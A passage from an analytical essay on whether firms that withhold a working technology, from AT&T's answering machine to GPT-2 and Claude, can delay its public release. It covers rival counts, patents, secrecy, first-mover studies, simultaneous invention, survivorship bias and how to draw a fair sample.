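| Monsanto and others, sterile seeds | Public opposition | A few | Unknown | Patents and a moratorium | Up to 22 years so far | 0 to 22 years | Nothing |

The answering machine was delayed nearly 70 times as long as Claude was. Misdating a prototype by a few months could reorder the first five rows, but it could not produce a difference that large.

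### Four possible explanations

A leader with few capable rivals should be able to delay a product for longer. In the earlier example, raising the number of rivals from one to ten cut the average delay from 17 months to 2.4. The abortion pill fits this explanation worst, because the United States had far more companies able to make it than China did, yet Americans waited years longer. GPT-2 fits poorly too, since more than five groups had copied it while the public was still waiting.

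It is more useful to count the rivals that are able to release a product, are allowed to, and have little to lose by doing so. This is nearly circular, since a product appears when some firm is ready to sell it, so the count is informative only if an outsider can make it in advance. Outsiders can sometimes judge what a firm has to lose. In the 1990s they could see that the firms with the most nicotine research also sold cigarettes, and in 2022 they could see that OpenAI had no search business to protect. Igami's study of disk drives supports counting firms this way, because the incumbents were capable of moving early and still moved late.

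A high cost of copying should also lengthen the delay. Mythos Preview fits this pattern worst. Very few companies could afford to train such a model, but OpenAI was selling one about as good as the preliminary version within two and a half months. As with Stable Diffusion, a rival can already have spent much of the money by the time the leader decides to wait.

Cost affects who can end the delay. Two students with donated computing power could end it for GPT-2, but only a handful of well-known companies could for Mythos Preview. A leader can at least talk to those companies, and a government can pressure them.

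Exclusive legal control fits the table better. The best evidence is the same invention under different rules. Chinese firms, which no patent blocked, were making the abortion pill about three years after France approved it. Magnetic recording reached German buyers about a year after AT&T's trial, but an answering machine needed access to AT&T's lines and took 17 years. The e-cigarette fits worst, because Philip Morris had no legal right to stop others, yet the public probably still waited five to ten years. Legal control also delays a product only if the owner uses it that way, and neither Google nor the first owners of the sterile-seed patent did.

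Secrecy about what works should also slow rivals down. AT&T's recorder fits this expectation least, since Hickman's notebook stayed hidden for about 60 years without delaying the Germans. Anthropic was much more secretive about its methods than Google, but rivals caught up with both.

Secrecy can work when it separates whole research communities. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a study of the First World War, when scientists on each side largely lost access to the other side's journals. The share of citations going to enemy research fell by 85%, and the two sides' topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, an American mathematician was stuck for 20 years on a kind of problem that Soviet researchers had studied extensively. A single firm cannot isolate its rivals like that if its engineers can resign and its researchers publish papers.

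A firm that doesn't sell its product keeps rivals from learning how much people want it, but the firm may not learn this either, as Google's experience with chatbots suggests.

Eleven cases are too few to separate these explanations, because four conditions that can each be present or absent give 16 combinations. The five shortest delays all involve software released since 2019, and the clearest examples of legal control began before 1990, so era could explain part of the difference.

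### How long first sellers had a market to themselves

Rivals seem to arrive faster than they once did. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long it took for later competitors to begin entering the market after each of 46 major product innovations was commercially introduced in the United States. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

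They attribute most of the fall to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, which reduced the first seller's cost advantage. Growing markets also helped. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a review of later research, also concludes that competitors seem to imitate and replace new products faster than they used to.

The interval fell from 33 years to 3.4 in about three-quarters of a century, halving roughly every 23 years. At that rate, it would have been about ten months by 2022. This is only an extrapolation from data that end in 1986, and 46 products spread over a century leave few in any one period. Still, it suggests that delays of a few months in AI may be partly due to a long trend and not only to the nature of software.

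Agarwal and Gort measure their intervals from the first sale, which gives rivals a product to copy. Without that product, rivals could take longer than these intervals. They could also be much quicker if they had started their own work years before the leader's product was ready.

### What the first seller gains

Fear of losing a market for good is one reason to end restraint early. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) found that selling first protects a company much less than many companies assume. They studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, mostly consumer goods, using articles and books written as close as possible to the events. They could trace the first seller in detail in 36 of the 50 categories.

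Of those 36 first sellers, 17 (47%) had failed and only four (11%) still led their markets. The average market share was 10%. Golder and Tellis chose some of the categories because they had famous pioneers or long-lasting leaders, so first sellers might have done even worse in a random sample of categories.

The firms that led each market during its early growth did much better: only 8% failed, and their average market share was 28%. They entered an average of 13 years after the first seller, or five years in categories that began after the Second World War. A cautious leader can therefore often enter later and still win. But the study did not separate the effect of timing from advertising, price or quality. It also measured market share rather than profit, so a first seller that eventually failed may have made good money before then.

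The dates also give a rough idea of how long working products usually wait to be sold. In 26 of the 36 categories, the first working model and the first sale came in the same year. The longest gap among the other ten was 25 years, for colour television, which Bell Laboratories had working in 1929 and RCA first sold in 1954. Long gaps were unusual, at least among products that eventually reached the market, and some must have occurred because the product wasn't ready to sell. A prototype that its maker kept secret would often be missing from the trade press.

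When the first product on sale fails, it can also be unclear when the public's wait ended. Trommer's Red Letter, the first light beer, went on sale in 1961, but Miller Lite, which came to dominate the category, did not arrive until 1975. Measuring the wait to Miller Lite instead makes it 14 years longer. The same problem arises with chatbots, because BlenderBot 3 came out before ChatGPT but few people wanted it.

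### How often several inventors have the same thing

If most inventions have several independent inventors, one who holds back can rarely delay the technology for long. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of simultaneous discovery or invention. Lemley (2011) argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams, working independently, invent almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed for the telephone on the same day, and at least eight people developed steamboats.

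Lemley, a law professor, explains that inventors respond to the same demand and build on the same earlier work. A cheaper or better component, such as a longer-lasting battery, can also make an idea practical for many of them at once.

In their 2011 reply to Lemley on IPWatchdog, John Howells and Ron Katznelson said they had checked four of his 33 historical examples and found errors in all four. They did not describe their choice as random, and critics have good reason to start with the examples that look weakest, so the four may not be representative. A random sample with this result would be strong evidence against the whole set, because even if half of the 33 examples were faulty, four random picks would all be faulty only about 4% of the time. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley complained of insults and personal attacks.

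Part of the dispute is about what counts as the same invention. Lemley credits William Sawyer and Albon Man with the light bulb that Thomas Edison improved. Howells and Katznelson, in a summary on IPWatchdog, object that the courts found Sawyer and Man's patent invalid and that their lamps lasted only a few hours. The lamps' short life matters more for measuring delay than the patent does, because a household needs a lamp that works about as well as Edison's. Lemley's near-simultaneity is also too loose here, because if the first inventor holds back, the public could still wait several years for the second.

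Lists of famous coincidences also cannot give a rate of simultaneous invention, because nobody lists the inventions that had only one inventor. Clancy reviews attempts to estimate that rate. Studies of academic papers suggest that 2% to 3% of discoveries have a simultaneous rival. American patent records give a far lower figure. Until 2013 the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two groups claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these between 1998 and 2014, or about 0.02% of the successful applications from a comparable period.

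More people work on important ideas, so a second discovery tends to come sooner. If the chance that somebody else publishes a discovery is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 54% to 67%. At 10% a year, which Clancy offers as an illustration for an important idea, that chance drops to 12%, and half of such ideas would have a second discoverer within about six and a half years.

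In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) looked only at important inventions, taking about 190 from a Wikipedia timeline covering 1800 to 1970 and searching for other inventors of each. He found other serious attempts or workable descriptions for 105 of them (55%). For 72 (38%), more than one inventor succeeded or came close. The proportions varied little by decade or type of invention. He had to make many judgement calls about which efforts were independent.

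Potter's figures suggest that a leader with an important technology may well have close rivals, but for most of the inventions he studied he found no second success or near-success. Some of those inventors might have had rivals if they had kept quiet, because people usually stop working on a problem once someone else has solved it. A firm that demonstrates a product and then refuses to sell it leaves rivals with a reason to continue.

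### Cases that nobody remembers

The known cases overstate how often restraint fails. People remember Google's unreleased chatbot because ChatGPT became famous. If every firm able to build a product had quietly shelved it, no entrant would have succeeded and the case would probably be unknown.

This bias can be very large. Suppose that leaders withhold 100 technologies, and that rivals soon release 50 of them while nobody releases the other 50. If historians notice 80% of the technologies that rivals released but only 10% of those that stayed unreleased, they will know of 40 failures of restraint and five successes. They will conclude that restraint fails 89% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

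Early studies of first sellers had a similar problem because they drew on databases that included only surviving firms. They put the average first seller's market share at about 30%. Golder and Tellis found an average of 19% among the surviving first sellers in their own data, and 10% when they included the ones that failed.

Some researchers have looked for the forgotten cases. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled about 160 candidate examples of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned. He wrote on the legal site Verfassungsblog in 2022 that some of the delays lasted decades or even centuries. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts collects cases in which somebody gave up substantial value to avoid harming others. AI Impacts also lists geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*,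 and values it at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

These collections show that lasting restraint is easy to overlook, but they cannot show how common it is, because their compilers set out to find examples of it. Many of Maas's candidates still need investigation, and some may resemble the case of sterile seeds, where the technology might never have worked or sold. Geoengineering depends more on governments and international organisations than on any one firm.

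*No True Scotland*, by Maas, warns that people are quick to dismiss historical cases, and that choosing which cases count can make a theory impossible to disprove. Someone who excludes the abortion pill because it had a patent and the answering machine because AT&T was a monopoly will always conclude that restraint fails. It is fairer to conclude only that restraint tends to fail without protection like a patent or monopoly.

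### When lateness passes for caution

A firm that was simply slow has reason to say later that it was careful, because customers and regulators think better of caution than of incompetence. The firm's own engineers may prefer that version too. Historians who believe such claims will count delays that never happened, because a firm with nothing ready to release held nothing back. Google's chatbot could count as a delay of more than six months or as no delay at all, depending on which of Pichai's explanations is right.

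Firms sometimes misremember the order in which they entered a market. Golder and Tellis describe a large business database in which 52% of companies classified themselves as pioneers, including several direct competitors in the same category. The database's loose definition allowed more than one pioneer per category, but faulty memory and pride probably also raised the figure. Successful firms may come to believe they were first once the real first seller has disappeared.

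The best evidence that a firm chose to wait is a record made before a rival's release. Managers at AT&T and Philip Morris wrote down their reasons in private, years before anyone could accuse them of missing an opportunity. When Google announced Meena and OpenAI announced GPT-2, each publicly explained why it was withholding its model. The evidence for the first Claude is weaker, because Anthropic's account appeared only after ChatGPT was released. Even an early record proves only that the firm intended to wait, and it can be wrong about whether the product was ready.

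Self-serving accounts make restraint look more effective than it was, and forgotten cases make it look less effective. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### How to draw a fair sample

A fair sample would consist of technologies that worked, chosen before anyone checked whether they reached the market. Researchers could list every working system described in certain journals, patents and conference demonstrations over a fixed period, then draw from the list at random. For AI, they could take every paper from a given year that reports a new model. They would then look for statements from that time about whether the developer planned to release the system, and why.

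One group of judges, who don't know what happened next, should decide whether a competent firm with less to lose could have released each product. Another group could then trace the first comparable release by anyone. Trade directories would help with older products. Agarwal and Gort (1996) used the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers* to follow every firm that entered or left 25 new product markets. But a directory lists a product only once somebody sells it, so it can show when a delay ended but not when it began.

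The average wait must include products that nobody has released by the end of the study. If two products waited one and two years and a third is still unreleased after ten, leaving out the third gives an average of 1.5 years. Including it as a wait of at least ten years raises the average to more than four.

A random sample of 100 withheld technologies would show what share rivals released within a year, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. A sample of eleven, even a random one, would have a margin of about 30 points. The larger sample would still miss projects that firms never patented, published or demonstrated. A second sample, drawn from internal papers like those of AT&T and Philip Morris, could show how many shelved products the public record leaves out.
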